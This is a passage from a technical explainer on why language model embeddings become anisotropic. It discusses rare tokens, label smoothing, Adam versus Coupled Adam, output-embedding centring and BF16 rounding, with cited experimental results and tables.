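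In two dimensions, the hidden states (1, 2), (1, −2) and (3, 0) all have a positive first coordinate, so (−1, 0) is a uniformly negative direction, meaning that its dot product with each of them is negative. Adding a hidden state at (−1, 0) leaves no such direction, because the origin is then half of (−1, 0) plus a quarter each of (1, 2) and (1, −2).

### Does the condition hold in practice?

Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization makes the condition almost certain to hold. This step subtracts from each hidden state the average of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies entry j by a learned gain gⱼ and adds a learned bias bⱼ. The normalized entries add up to zero, so every resulting hidden state h satisfies

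Σⱼ hⱼ/gⱼ = Σⱼ bⱼ/gⱼ

This equation defines a hyperplane that misses the origin unless the sum on the right is exactly 0. Training would hardly ever produce that value by chance.

The argument proves that a uniformly negative direction exists but shows little about how strong its effect is. If the hyperplane passes very close to the origin, moving along this direction barely lowers a token's score. The argument also doesn't apply to Llama and many other recent models, whose normalization neither subtracts the average nor adds a bias.

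When the hyperplane lies far from the origin, all hidden states have the same large component perpendicular to it. A shared direction is then useful to the model because a token vector that points opposite to this component gets the same low score in every context. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which looks for poorly trained tokens in language models, similarly interprets their common direction as a learned constant that reliably gives very negative scores to tokens that are never correct.

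Although the optimum is infinitely far away, the vector's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps when the step size is constant. This is because each update is proportional to the token's probability, which falls exponentially as the vector moves outwards.

Absent tokens can share a direction even if no direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state. When the origin lies inside the convex hull of the hidden states, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite point, which is the same for every absent token. If the hidden states are normally distributed with mean h̄ and covariance S, the Cᵢ are all similar and the token's probability is small, this point lies near −S⁻¹h̄. A nonzero average hidden state is therefore enough to move the embeddings of all absent tokens away from the origin, towards the same point.

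### From absent tokens to rare ones

For a token that does appear occasionally, Gao and colleagues split the loss into (1 − ε)·F(w) + ε·G(w). The share of sentences that contain the token is ε, F is the average loss on the sentences without it, and G is the average loss on the sentences with it. They assume that F is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some α > 0 in every direction. They also assume that G curves downwards by at most β and stays between −B and B. If ε < α/(α + β), the squared distance between the minimum of F and the minimum of the full loss is at most

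4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

With α = β = B = 1, the embedding of a token that appears in 1 percent of sentences ends up within 0.2 of the minimum of F, and the embedding of one that appears in 0.01 percent ends up within 0.02. Two rare tokens are absent from mostly the same sentences, so their versions of F have nearly the same minimum, and their embeddings end up close to each other.

A strongly convex function always has a finite minimum, so the strong convexity assumption can't hold when the optimum is infinite. Weight decay, which penalizes long vectors, can add the missing curvature, but α may then be no larger than the penalty itself. With α = 0.01, the bound applies only to tokens that appear in fewer than about 1 percent of sentences. For the token that appears in 0.01 percent of sentences, the bound loosens from 0.02 to 0.2.

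The theory also holds all other parameters fixed, which is a bigger limitation. In real training, the hidden states and token embeddings change together from random starting values, so a direction that is uniformly negative at one step may not be later. The common enemies effect doesn't depend on a fixed direction. At each step, all incorrect tokens move along the same line, and two rare tokens with similar probabilities move by nearly the same amount, so they stay together even if the line's direction changes between steps.

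### A shifted cloud, not a narrow cone

The wedge in the uncentred projection could come from token embeddings squeezed into a narrow cone or from a round cloud of embeddings that lies away from the origin. Centring the embeddings distinguishes the two cases. The table below gives the partition-function ratio of the token embeddings of eight models before and after centring, where 1 means isotropic.

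| Model | Mean norm | Mean norm ÷ average length | Ratio before centring | Ratio after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| BERT-base-cased | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| BERT-large-uncased | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| BERT-large-cased | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.53 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
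| GPT-2, 12 layers | 2.05 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 2.04 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Centring brings the ratio to at least 0.87 in every model except RoBERTa-large, so most of the unevenness that this measure detects is a shift of the whole cloud. The cone is also not especially narrow. Even in RoBERTa-large, which has the lowest ratio, the average cosine between two token embeddings is only 0.33, an angle of about 71 degrees.

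The ratios before centring closely follow the approximation e^(−‖μ‖), which gives 0.39 for BERT-base-uncased and 0.08 for RoBERTa-large. The exception is the 24-layer GPT-2. Its mean norm of 2.04 implies a ratio of about 0.13, but its ratio is given as 0.52, so either the norm or the ratio must be wrong.

RoBERTa-large is less exceptional than it appears, because the partition-function ratio depends on vector length. Its token embeddings have an average length of 4.36, compared with 1.40 for BERT-base-uncased. Scaling them down to BERT's length would raise the ratio after centring from 0.64 to about 0.95, assuming a roughly normal spread along the main direction. Removing the 11 highest-variance directions without rescaling raises it to 0.96, so some of the unevenness that remains after centring lies in a few directions.

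Short vectors also make the other models' embeddings look more evenly spread across directions than they are. For BERT-base-uncased, a ratio of 0.98 can occur when a single direction holds about 4 percent of the variance, nearly 30 times what it would hold if all directions had equal shares. Tokens of similar frequency remain close together after centring.

Whether the drift does harm depends on whether the vectors form a cone or a shifted cloud. Adding the same vector c to every output vector adds h · c to every score, and the softmax cancels it. A common shift therefore leaves all predictions unchanged, and for the same reason the loss doesn't pull the cloud back to the origin. Gao and colleagues worried that the drift limits how well the model can separate tokens when it predicts the next one, but a common shift can't have that effect through the output scores. With weight tying, the shift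 also changes the model's input, where it may not cancel.

Gao and colleagues proposed to widen the cone by adding the average cosine between token embeddings to the loss. With ŵᵢ for the i-th embedding scaled to length one, the extra term is

(γ/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ŵᵢ · ŵⱼ = γ (‖average of the ŵᵢ‖² − 1/N)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This cosine regularization is thus a penalty on the mean norm of the scaled embeddings, so it moves the cloud back towards the origin. In an English–German translation model, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.3 to 28.4. In a recurrent language model, it lowered perplexity from 65.8 to 64.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of 64 corresponds to a choice among 64 equally likely tokens. These gains suggest that limiting the shift can help, but they don't test whether rare tokens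 cause it, since the penalty acts on the whole vocabulary.

### Tokens that received only pushes

The 994 reserved tokens in BERT-base-uncased's vocabulary provide a direct test of the role of rare tokens, because they never occurred in training, either as input or as the correct answer. Every prediction therefore pushed their vectors away from a hidden state. Their starting values were random, so any similarity between them and other tokens must come from training.

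These unused tokens have an average cosine of 0.63 with the rare tokens near the end of the vocabulary, which is sorted roughly by frequency, and 0.27 with the most frequent tokens, such as "to". The mean norm in the table implies an average of about 0.45 for two random tokens, so rare tokens are more similar to the unused ones than average, and frequent tokens are less similar. RoBERTa shows the same pattern when the comparison uses the last 1,000 tokens of its vocabulary instead of unused tokens.

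This is good evidence that pushes produce the direction that rare tokens share, but pushes alone don't explain the value of 0.27 for frequent tokens. If all tokens had started around the origin and the pushes and pulls had balanced exactly, frequent tokens should have moved the opposite way. Something else must have moved the whole vocabulary, such as the optimizer or the gradients that reach the embeddings through the model's input.

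Later work uses the shared direction to find tokens that the model has hardly learned. *Fishing for Magikarp* averages the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and ranks all other tokens by their cosine distance from this average. *MUTANT* (2025) applies the method to models with the LLaMA-3.2-1B architecture and tied weights, after adding a few dummy tokens that never occur in the training data.

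### Freezing the rare tokens

Yu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare tokens also affect the rest of the vocabulary. They trained a six-layer Transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, and divided its vocabulary of 44,256 tokens by frequency into a frequent group (30 percent), a medium group (50 percent) and a rare group (20 percent). Early in training, the rare group separated from the others, and then the other groups began to degenerate as well. They then trained the model with the rare embeddings frozen at their random starting values.

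| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition-function ratio, normal training | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Partition-function ratio, rare tokens frozen | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity, normal training | 16.6 | 224 | 814 | 20.8 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens frozen | 16.5 | 234 | 3,018 | 20.8 |

The rare group's ratio is not very informative here, because frozen random vectors are isotropic by construction. The ratios of the frequent and medium groups are more informative, because they roughly doubled even though those embeddings trained as usual. If the ratio is approximated as e^(−‖μ‖), the norm of the frequent group's mean vector fell from about 0.85 to 0.17.

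The timing also supports this explanation. When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare tokens partway through training, the rare group's ratio dropped steeply. The frequent group's ratio then fell too, and frequent and rare tokens became more similar. They ran each setting only once, so small differences, such as 16.6 versus 16.5, may be noise, but the changes in the ratio are large.

The gradient for the hidden state suggests how rare tokens can influence the others:

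∂L/∂h = Σᵥ p(v) w(v) − w(y)

Training moves the hidden state towards the correct token's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all token vectors. Early in training, when probabilities are nearly equal, the rare group contributes a fifth of this average. Hidden states therefore tend to move in the opposite direction to the rare tokens' drift. This makes the hidden states more alike, so later pushes on each token's vector point in more similar directions, even for frequent tokens.

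Yu and colleagues also blocked individual parts of the rare tokens' gradient. Removing only the pushes from positions where another rare token was correct barely changed the overall ratio, from 0.29 to 0.32. Removing the pushes from positions where a non-rare token was correct had a much larger effect and cut perplexity on rare tokens almost tenfold. They concluded that these pushes are the main cause. But rare tokens are seldom correct, so there are far more pushes of this second kind, and their larger effect may be due more to their number than to anything else about them.

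Freezing rare tokens makes the model much worse at predicting them. Yu and colleagues therefore developed adaptive gradient gating, which keeps the pulls and weakens the pushes. It counts how often each token appeared over roughly the last pass through the data and scales down the pushes on rare tokens accordingly. In a model with 358 million parameters, the partition-function ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.81, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. When the gating did not weaken pushes from non-rare positions, the ratio was 0.37, no better than in normal training.

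Gating also made the rare embeddings more meaningful. After normal training, the five nearest neighbours of "policymakers" were "Steam", "death", "reason" and the fragments "Venezuel" and "includ". With gating, they included "politicians", "activists" and "economists".

Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, below the 146 for medium-frequency tokens. Part of this improvement may come from giving rare tokens more probability in every context. The model predicted 345 different rare tokens on the test text, compared with 91 after normal training and 300 in the human-written original.

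### Smoothing the training signal

All these experiments measured token embeddings, whereas text embeddings come from hidden states. The blog post *How word frequency affects language models* raises the question of whether reducing the influence of frequency during training would also make a model's representations less anisotropic. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) and measured the anisotropy of the hidden states.

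Normally the correct token has a target of 1 and all others have a target of 0. Label smoothing lowers the correct token's target to 1 − α and divides α among the other tokens. The gradient for a token v becomes (p(v) − t(v))h, where t(v) is its target, so a token's embedding moves towards the hidden state h whenever the token's probability is below its target. Absent tokens also no longer have an optimum at infinity, because the loss keeps growing as the probability of a token with a positive target approaches 0.

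Ordinary label smoothing divides α equally among tokens. Syntactic smoothing gives more of it to tokens that occur as the same parts of speech as the correct token, so a rare verb receives a pull when another verb is correct. Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained an eight-layer RoBERTa model on about 10 million tokens with each method. In the paced versions, α fell to zero over the course of training.

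They also measured frequency bias with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The bias is the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more frequent words, minus its accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the rarer words.

| Training | α | Frequency bias (points) | Average cosine of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 9.8 | 0.51 |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.40 |
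| Label smoothing | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.40 |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.34 |
| Syntactic smoothing, paced | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.40 |
| Syntactic smoothing, paced | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.35 |
| Syntactic smoothing, paced | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.31 |

Every form of smoothing lowered the average cosine, so the training target affects how strongly hidden states concentrate. Dividing α equally was enough to lower the average from 0.51 to 0.40, so knowledge of grammar accounts for only part of the effect.

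The link with frequency bias is weaker. Diehl Martinez and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between bias and average cosine over the second half of training. Across the eight finished models in the table, the correlation is 0.60, but it drops to 0.16 without the normally trained model. Syntactic smoothing with α = 0.5 removed the frequency bias almost entirely, but the average cosine was still 0.34, two-thirds of its original value.

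Rare tokens may therefore explain part of the concentration in hidden states, but there seems to be another cause, especially since character-level models can also be anisotropic and have no long tail of rare tokens. None of these experiments measured text embeddings after contrastive training, which compares whole texts and no longer pushes every incorrect token in the vocabulary away from each hidden state.

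## Why does the choice of optimizer matter?

In models such as BERT and GPT-2, the average of the output vectors lies far from the origin. Plain gradient descent can't move this average, but Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, can.

### Gradients that sum to zero

The common enemies effect accounts for the direction in which each token moves but not for the distance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, fill this gap by adding up the gradients of all token vectors at one position:

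Σᵥ ∂L/∂w(v) = Σᵥ (p(v) − 1[v = y]) h

= (Σᵥ p(v) − 1) h

= (1 − 1) h = 0

The second line holds because exactly one token is correct, and the third because the probabilities add up to 1. Gradient descent subtracts η times each gradient, so the updates also add up to zero, and the mean vector μ = (1/N) Σᵥ w(v) stays at its random starting value, close to the origin. The same is true for a batch, whose gradient is an average of such terms, and for gradient descent with momentum, which uses a weighted sum of past gradients.

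The argument constrains the mean vector but not the average cosine. Suppose 90 percent of the tokens lie at −1 along some direction and 10 percent at +9. Their mean is zero, but the two vectors in most pairs point the same way, and the average cosine is 0.64. Early training could produce a mild version of this pattern, since rare and frequent tokens move in opposite directions at that stage. Gradient descent can therefore make rare tokens similar to one another without moving the mean.

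### Adam's two moments

Gradient descent uses the same step size for every parameter. Adam adapts the step size to each one, and for this purpose it keeps two running averages for every entry of every vector. With g for the current gradient of that entry, they are

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

and the update is −η · m/(√s + ε). The first moment, m, is a smoothed gradient, and the second moment, s, tracks the typical squared size of the gradient. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so the second moment mostly reflects the last few dozen steps.

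The first moments of all tokens still sum to zero, because they are weighted sums of gradients that do. Dividing by √s preserves this sum only if s is the same for every token, and in practice s grows with token frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show why by splitting the expected squared gradient of a token with frequency f and predicted probability p:

E[g²] = E[h²] · ( f · E[(1 − p)² | token correct] + (1 − f) · E[p² | token incorrect] )

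This assumes that the size of the hidden state doesn't depend on the token. In measurements on models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the first conditional average was unrelated to frequency, while the second was nearly proportional to it. Both terms in the brackets are therefore roughly proportional to f. Direct measurements of the second moment support this, since a straight line through the origin explained 85 percent of its variance on average.

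If s is proportional to f, the step for a given gradient is proportional to 1/√f, so a token that is 100 times rarer gets steps 10 times as large. Larger steps help the model learn rare tokens from their few appearances, but they also magnify the updates to those tokens between appearances.

### One step with three tokens

In this example, a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. At one position, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token is correct. The table leaves out momentum and a scale factor common to all tokens.

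| Token | Frequency | Gradient | Gradient descent update | Adam update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, correct | 0.64 | −0.5h | +0.5h | +0.5h/0.80 = +0.63h |
| Medium | 0.32 | +0.3h | −0.3h | −0.3h/0.57 = −0.53h |
| Rare | 0.04 | +0.2h | −0.2h | −0.2h/0.20 = −1.00h |
| Sum | | 0 | 0 | −0.9h |

Under Adam, the rare token's vector moves furthest even though its gradient is the smallest, and the average of the three vectors moves against the direction of the hidden state.

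This one step shows that the mean can drift, but not which way it moves over a whole training run. If the rare token had been correct, its update would have been +4h and the sum about +2.8h. With the same hidden state and probabilities, the sum averages −0.59h over the three possible answers, weighted by frequency. If the probabilities matched the frequencies, the average would be zero. A model with constant second moments might therefore stop drifting once it had learned how common each token is.

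### The direction over a whole run

However, the second moments are not constant. Kar (2026) points out in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that a rare token's second moment is largest just after the token appears, then decays until the token appears again. Adam therefore divides the pull by a large number and the later pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.

Kar also shows that each step changes every coordinate of the mean by exactly −η times the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the first moment m and the scaling factor 1/(√s + ε). The sign is easiest to see for the output bias, a learned constant that some models add to each token's score. Tokens that have not appeared recently have a positive first moment, because every push contributes a positive gradient, and they have a large scaling factor. The covariance is then positive, so the average bias falls. By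 the same reasoning, the mean vector should move against the average hidden state.

To test this, Kar trained a small language model on artificial text, without weight tying. Half of the model's 4,096 vocabulary items never occurred in the text. The average score in the table is the mean of all tokens' scores before the softmax, and it would stay at zero if neither the mean vector nor the average bias moved.

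| Optimizer | Average score | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | 3.467 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.00 | 3.499 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −8.45 | 3.537 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95, with weight decay | −16.04 | 3.558 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −46.83 | 3.603 |

The average score became negative in every run with ordinary Adam, as the three-token step suggests. The many unused tokens probably exaggerate the size of the effect.

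Adam also moves unused tokens farther than gradient descent does. Under gradient descent, their outward movement slows as their probability shrinks. Adam largely removes this slowdown because dividing by √s rescales even a tiny gradient to a step of normal size. Sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient, is the extreme case. Kar proves that under it the bias of an unused token falls by η at every step, so the distance grows linearly rather than logarithmically. In the experiment, the average log-probability of unused tokens was −27.4 with Adam at β₂ = 0.95 and −13.5 with gradient descent.

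The choice of optimizer also affects tokens that do occur. Under gradient descent, pushes and pulls balance when a token's average probability equals its frequency, but under Adam they can balance at a lower probability. With β₂ = 0.95, tokens that appeared less than once in 20 batches typically received about 7 percent of the probability that their frequency warranted. With β₂ = 0.999, they received 94 percent. In large training runs, where batches contain millions of tokens, Kar expects this bias to matter only for extremely rare tokens.

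Other optimizers besides Adam also move the mean. In a separate test on a simple classifier, RMSProp, Adafactor and Lion moved it, while Shampoo and Muon left it unchanged up to rounding error. Muon has become an alternative to Adam, but developers usually apply it only to the hidden layers and train the output layer with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The mean can therefore still drift in models trained with Muon.

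### Sharing one second moment

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed Coupled Adam, a small change to Adam, to remove the drift. It replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. All tokens then have the same step size for a given gradient, so the updates sum to zero again. The embeddings as a whole still move at about the same pace as with Adam.

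They trained each model with two optimizers for the token embeddings, standard Adam and Coupled Adam. All other parameters always used standard Adam, and all models had weight tying. The models with up to 760 million parameters follow the GPT-2 design, and their results are averages over three runs. The two larger models have a more recent design, and their results come from one run per setting. The word-similarity column gives the correlation between the cosine of two words' embeddings and human ratings of their similarity, averaged over four sets of word pairs. Each cell shows the value for standard Adam, then Coupled Adam.

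| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean norm | Mean norm ÷ average length | Word similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5B | 1.10 → 0.02 | 0.67 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.55 | 3.14 → 3.12 |
| 125M | 20B | 2.14 → 0.11 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.57 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760M | 20B | 1.21 → 0.03 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.58 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.67 → 0.05 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
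| 1.3B | 105B | 0.87 → 0.23 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.96 → 0.49 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

This is strong evidence that the per-token second moment causes most of the drift in the token table. The two versions of each model differ only in that quantity, and changing it cut the mean norm by about half in the largest run and by at least 70 percent in all the others. It also changed the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding, from −0.66 to 0.77 in the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens. With standard Adam, rare tokens had longer vectors, as expected if they had drifted furthest from the origin.

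The gain in word similarity is harder to interpret. It is large in the small models, but the larger ones already reached 0.52 to 0.55 with standard Adam and improved by only 0.11 to 0.15. The test also uses cosines of uncentred vectors, which a large common shift can distort. Centring the standard embeddings before the test would show how much of the gain comes from better relations between words and how much from a change in this shift.

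Coupled Adam's effect on the loss depends on the amount of training data. In the 125M model trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.97 (a drop in perplexity from about 20.7 to 19.5). But the 1.3B and 2.6B models did worse with Coupled Adam at 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. Their average accuracy on language tests also fell, from 40.2 to 39.6 percent and from 45.1 to 44.1 percent, respectively. With four times as much data, Coupled Adam lowered their loss by 0.001 and 0.002, too little for single runs to establish a benefit. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that the larger models needed more data because their batches were five times as large, which left fewer optimization steps for the same amount of text.

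When Coupled Adam lowers the loss, something other than the smaller drift may be responsible. Shifting all output vectors equally leaves every prediction unchanged, and Kar found a lower loss with Coupled Adam even in a model without weight tying, where the shift can't affect the input. In that model, Coupled Adam also largely removed the bias against rare tokens, which might explain the better predictions.

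### Gradient descent for the embeddings

If the zero-sum argument is right, gradient descent should also prevent the drift. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this on the 125M model by training its token embeddings using gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. Adam takes much larger steps than gradient descent because it divides by √s, so they tried multiplying the embeddings' learning rate by factors between 100 and 600 and kept the best one.

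| Training tokens | Loss, standard Adam | Loss, gradient descent | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5B | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.12 |
| 10B | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| 20B | 3.03 | 3.00 | 2.97 |

After 20 billion tokens of training, the mean norm was 0.01 with gradient descent, compared with 2.14 with standard Adam. Its word-similarity correlation was 0.54, close to Coupled Adam's 0.57. Gradient descent had the highest loss after 5 billion tokens but a lower loss than standard Adam by 20 billion, so adaptive step sizes seem to help mainly early in training.

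In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 404 million parameters at a high learning rate. Gradient descent with a momentum of 0.99 reached a final loss of 3.19, compared with 3.34 at a momentum of 0.9 and 3.30 for AdamW. They suggest that gradient descent did worse than Coupled Adam in the earlier study because of its lower momentum, since raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 makes sustained steps ten times as large. But a higher learning rate has much the same effect, and the best learning-rate factor in the earlier study was well inside the tested range. If momentum is the reason, it probably helps by averaging gradients over a longer period.

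### The drift that remains

The mean embedding still drifts somewhat under Coupled Adam. In the 2.6B model trained on 210 billion tokens, the mean norm reached 0.49, or 14 percent of the average vector length. The remaining drift grew with model size, training data and step size. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk increased the embeddings' step size over a 32-fold range in the 125M model, the mean norm rose from 0.01 to 1.32, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99.

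Much of that increase came from longer vectors, since the mean vector's norm rose only from 1 to 6 percent of the average vector length. The partition-function ratio fell from 0.97 to 0.01, but this greatly overstates the drift because the ratio also depends on vector length.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk guess that weight tying causes the remaining drift, but did not test this. The idea is plausible because a tied matrix also receives gradients for the input tokens, through the layers above, and nothing forces these to sum to zero over the vocabulary. These input gradients are also large enough to matter. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that they made up about 30 percent of the total gradient norm during the first 1,000 steps of training a one-billion-parameter model.

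Two other results fit the guess. Kar's model had no weight tying, and its average score stayed at zero under Coupled Adam, though the model was tiny and trained only briefly. In the gradient descent runs, which did have weight tying, the mean norm rose from below 0.005 after 5 billion tokens at the lowest learning rate to 0.02 after 20 billion at the highest. Output gradients alone can't produce this change in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors could. The only clean test would be to train one of the larger models with Coupled Adam and separate input and output matrices.

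Weight tying can't be the main source of the drift under standard Adam, because output vectors also drift in untied models. The input table in these models receives no output gradients, which may be why the average cosine between its vectors is close to zero in DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B. Lopardo and colleagues found that the input embeddings of an untied model stayed close to their starting values for the first 20,000 steps, with an average cosine of 0.87 between old and new vectors, compared with 0.56 for the output embeddings.

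### Centring the output embeddings

A more direct remedy is to subtract the mean vector μ after every optimization step. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) proposed this method, called μ-centering, in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* to make training more stable, not to improve the embeddings. As the mean vector grows, the scores h · w(v) can grow too, and very large scores can make the loss rise sharply late in training. A softer version, μ-loss, adds λ‖μ‖² to the training loss, with λ = 0.0001.

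They compared both with three existing remedies. Weight decay shrinks all the output vectors slightly at each training step. Logit soft-capping squeezes the scores into a fixed range. The z-loss penalizes the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, which especially discourages large positive scores. The tests covered five model sizes from 16 to 221 million parameters, each with seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. Very high learning rates cause instabilities in small models that otherwise appear in large ones.

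The table gives the learning rate sensitivity of the largest model. This is how much the final loss exceeds the best loss, averaged over the seven learning rates. A low value means training tolerates high rates well.

| Method | Without weight tying | With weight tying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Logit soft-capping | 0.073 | 0.055 |
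| μ-centering | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| μ-loss | 0.056 | 0.058 |

Both forms of centring did better than z-loss and about as well as soft-capping, and they added less than 1 percent to the training time. Whether a run diverges depends partly on chance, so the differences between the last three rows mean little. Stollenwerk and colleagues also confirmed that the mean norm grows strongly at high learning rates under weight decay, z-loss and soft-capping. These methods limit large scores but don't remove their cause.

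Centring leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, but *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that it changes the effect of z-loss when the two are combined, because z-loss depends on the absolute level of the scores.

### Why a harmless shift can ruin a training run

Centring helps even though a common shift of the output vectors changes neither the predictions nor the gradients. Chen and colleagues traced the harm from such a shift to rounding. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the values get larger. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, but 8 between 1,024 and 2,048.

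Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and 1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting 1,025 from both scores should leave these probabilities unchanged. But the new scores are −1,025 and −1,024, and BF16 rounds both to −1,024, so each token gets a probability of 0.5. Much smaller shifts also lose information, because BF16 values are 0.25 apart near −46.83, the average score in Kar's experiment.

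To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues varied only the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters. They trained the models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount, with a high learning rate of 0.1. All five runs in each of the two BF16 settings failed late in training. None of the five runs with 32-bit numbers failed, although their scores also grew. Centring, z-loss and gradient descent for the output layer each prevented the failures in BF16 and kept the rounding error small.

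These experiments used unusually high learning rates and no weight decay, so ordinary training runs may be less fragile. The experiments still show that the drift can be harmful without making the token embeddings less informative.

### From token embeddings to hidden states

The zero-sum argument also limits how far the drift can explain anisotropic text embeddings, which models compute from hidden states. Adding the same vector c to every output vector changes the hidden state's gradient, Σᵥ p(v)w(v) − w(y), by

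(Σᵥ p(v) − 1) c = 0

In a model without weight tying, a drift of the mean output vector does not affect the rest of the network, including the hidden states and text embeddings, except through rounding and penalties such as weight decay or z-loss. Only differences between tokens' output vectors can influence the hidden states, for example when the vectors of rare tokens move further than those of frequent ones.

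Weight tying creates another way for the optimizer to affect text embeddings. The mean output vector becomes part of every input embedding, so all texts enter the first layer with a shared component. Stollenwerk and colleagues note that this component acts like a constant bias, so later layers can learn to cancel it, but nothing guarantees that they do. BERT and RoBERTa, from which many embedding models descend, both use weight tying. Adam could also shift hidden states through its updates to the other layers, where the zero-sum argument doesn't apply.

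## Does the transformer create a shared direction without rare tokens?

Many models that read characters, sound or images have a strong shared direction, which would be unexpected if rare tokens were the only cause. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) therefore argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that the architecture itself, and self-attention in particular, tends to produce anisotropy. Their comparisons are good evidence that rare tokens are not the whole explanation, but the evidence that self-attention is a cause is weaker than the title suggests.

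### Characters, sound and images

At each layer, Godey and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states drawn from a whole dataset. They used WikiText-103 for text, Common Voice for speech and ImageNet for images.

| Input | Models | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Characters or bytes | CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM, ByT5 | High in at least one layer of every model |
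| Speech | wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Whisper | At least 0.2 in every layer of every model |
| Images, transformers | ViT, BEiT, DeiT, MiT | High in some layers of BEiT and DeiT, low throughout ViT, near 0 in MiT |
| Images, convolution-based | ResNet-50, EfficientNet, CvT, ConvNeXt, VAN | Near 0 except in ResNet-50 |

CharacterBERT and one version of CANINE read characters but still learn to predict words or pieces of words, so rare tokens could affect them through the loss. The other text models both read and predict characters or bytes. Their averages seem even higher, and ByT5's decoder is extremely anisotropic.

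These models still have some rare items. UTF-8 text never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values, and the others differ widely in frequency. Whisper takes speech as input but outputs text tokens, so it has an ordinary vocabulary with a long tail. wav2vec 2.0 is a cleaner case because it has no output vocabulary and is trained to pick the correct snippet of sound from a set of distractors. Its average cosine similarity is still at least 0.2 in every layer, far above chance.

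The image models fit the argument less well. ViT, MiT and CvT all use self-attention but have little or no anisotropy, so self-attention alone can't be sufficient to cause it. CvT is a vision transformer with convolutions added. Taken alone, the low averages of convolutional networks would seem to point to self-attention as the cause, because these networks combine neighbouring parts of an image through learned filters, usually without self-attention.

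Normalization may explain some of the differences. Several convolutional networks use batch normalization, which subtracts each coordinate's average over a batch, removing a shared mean. Godey and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation, since ConvNeXt is nearly isotropic without batch normalization.

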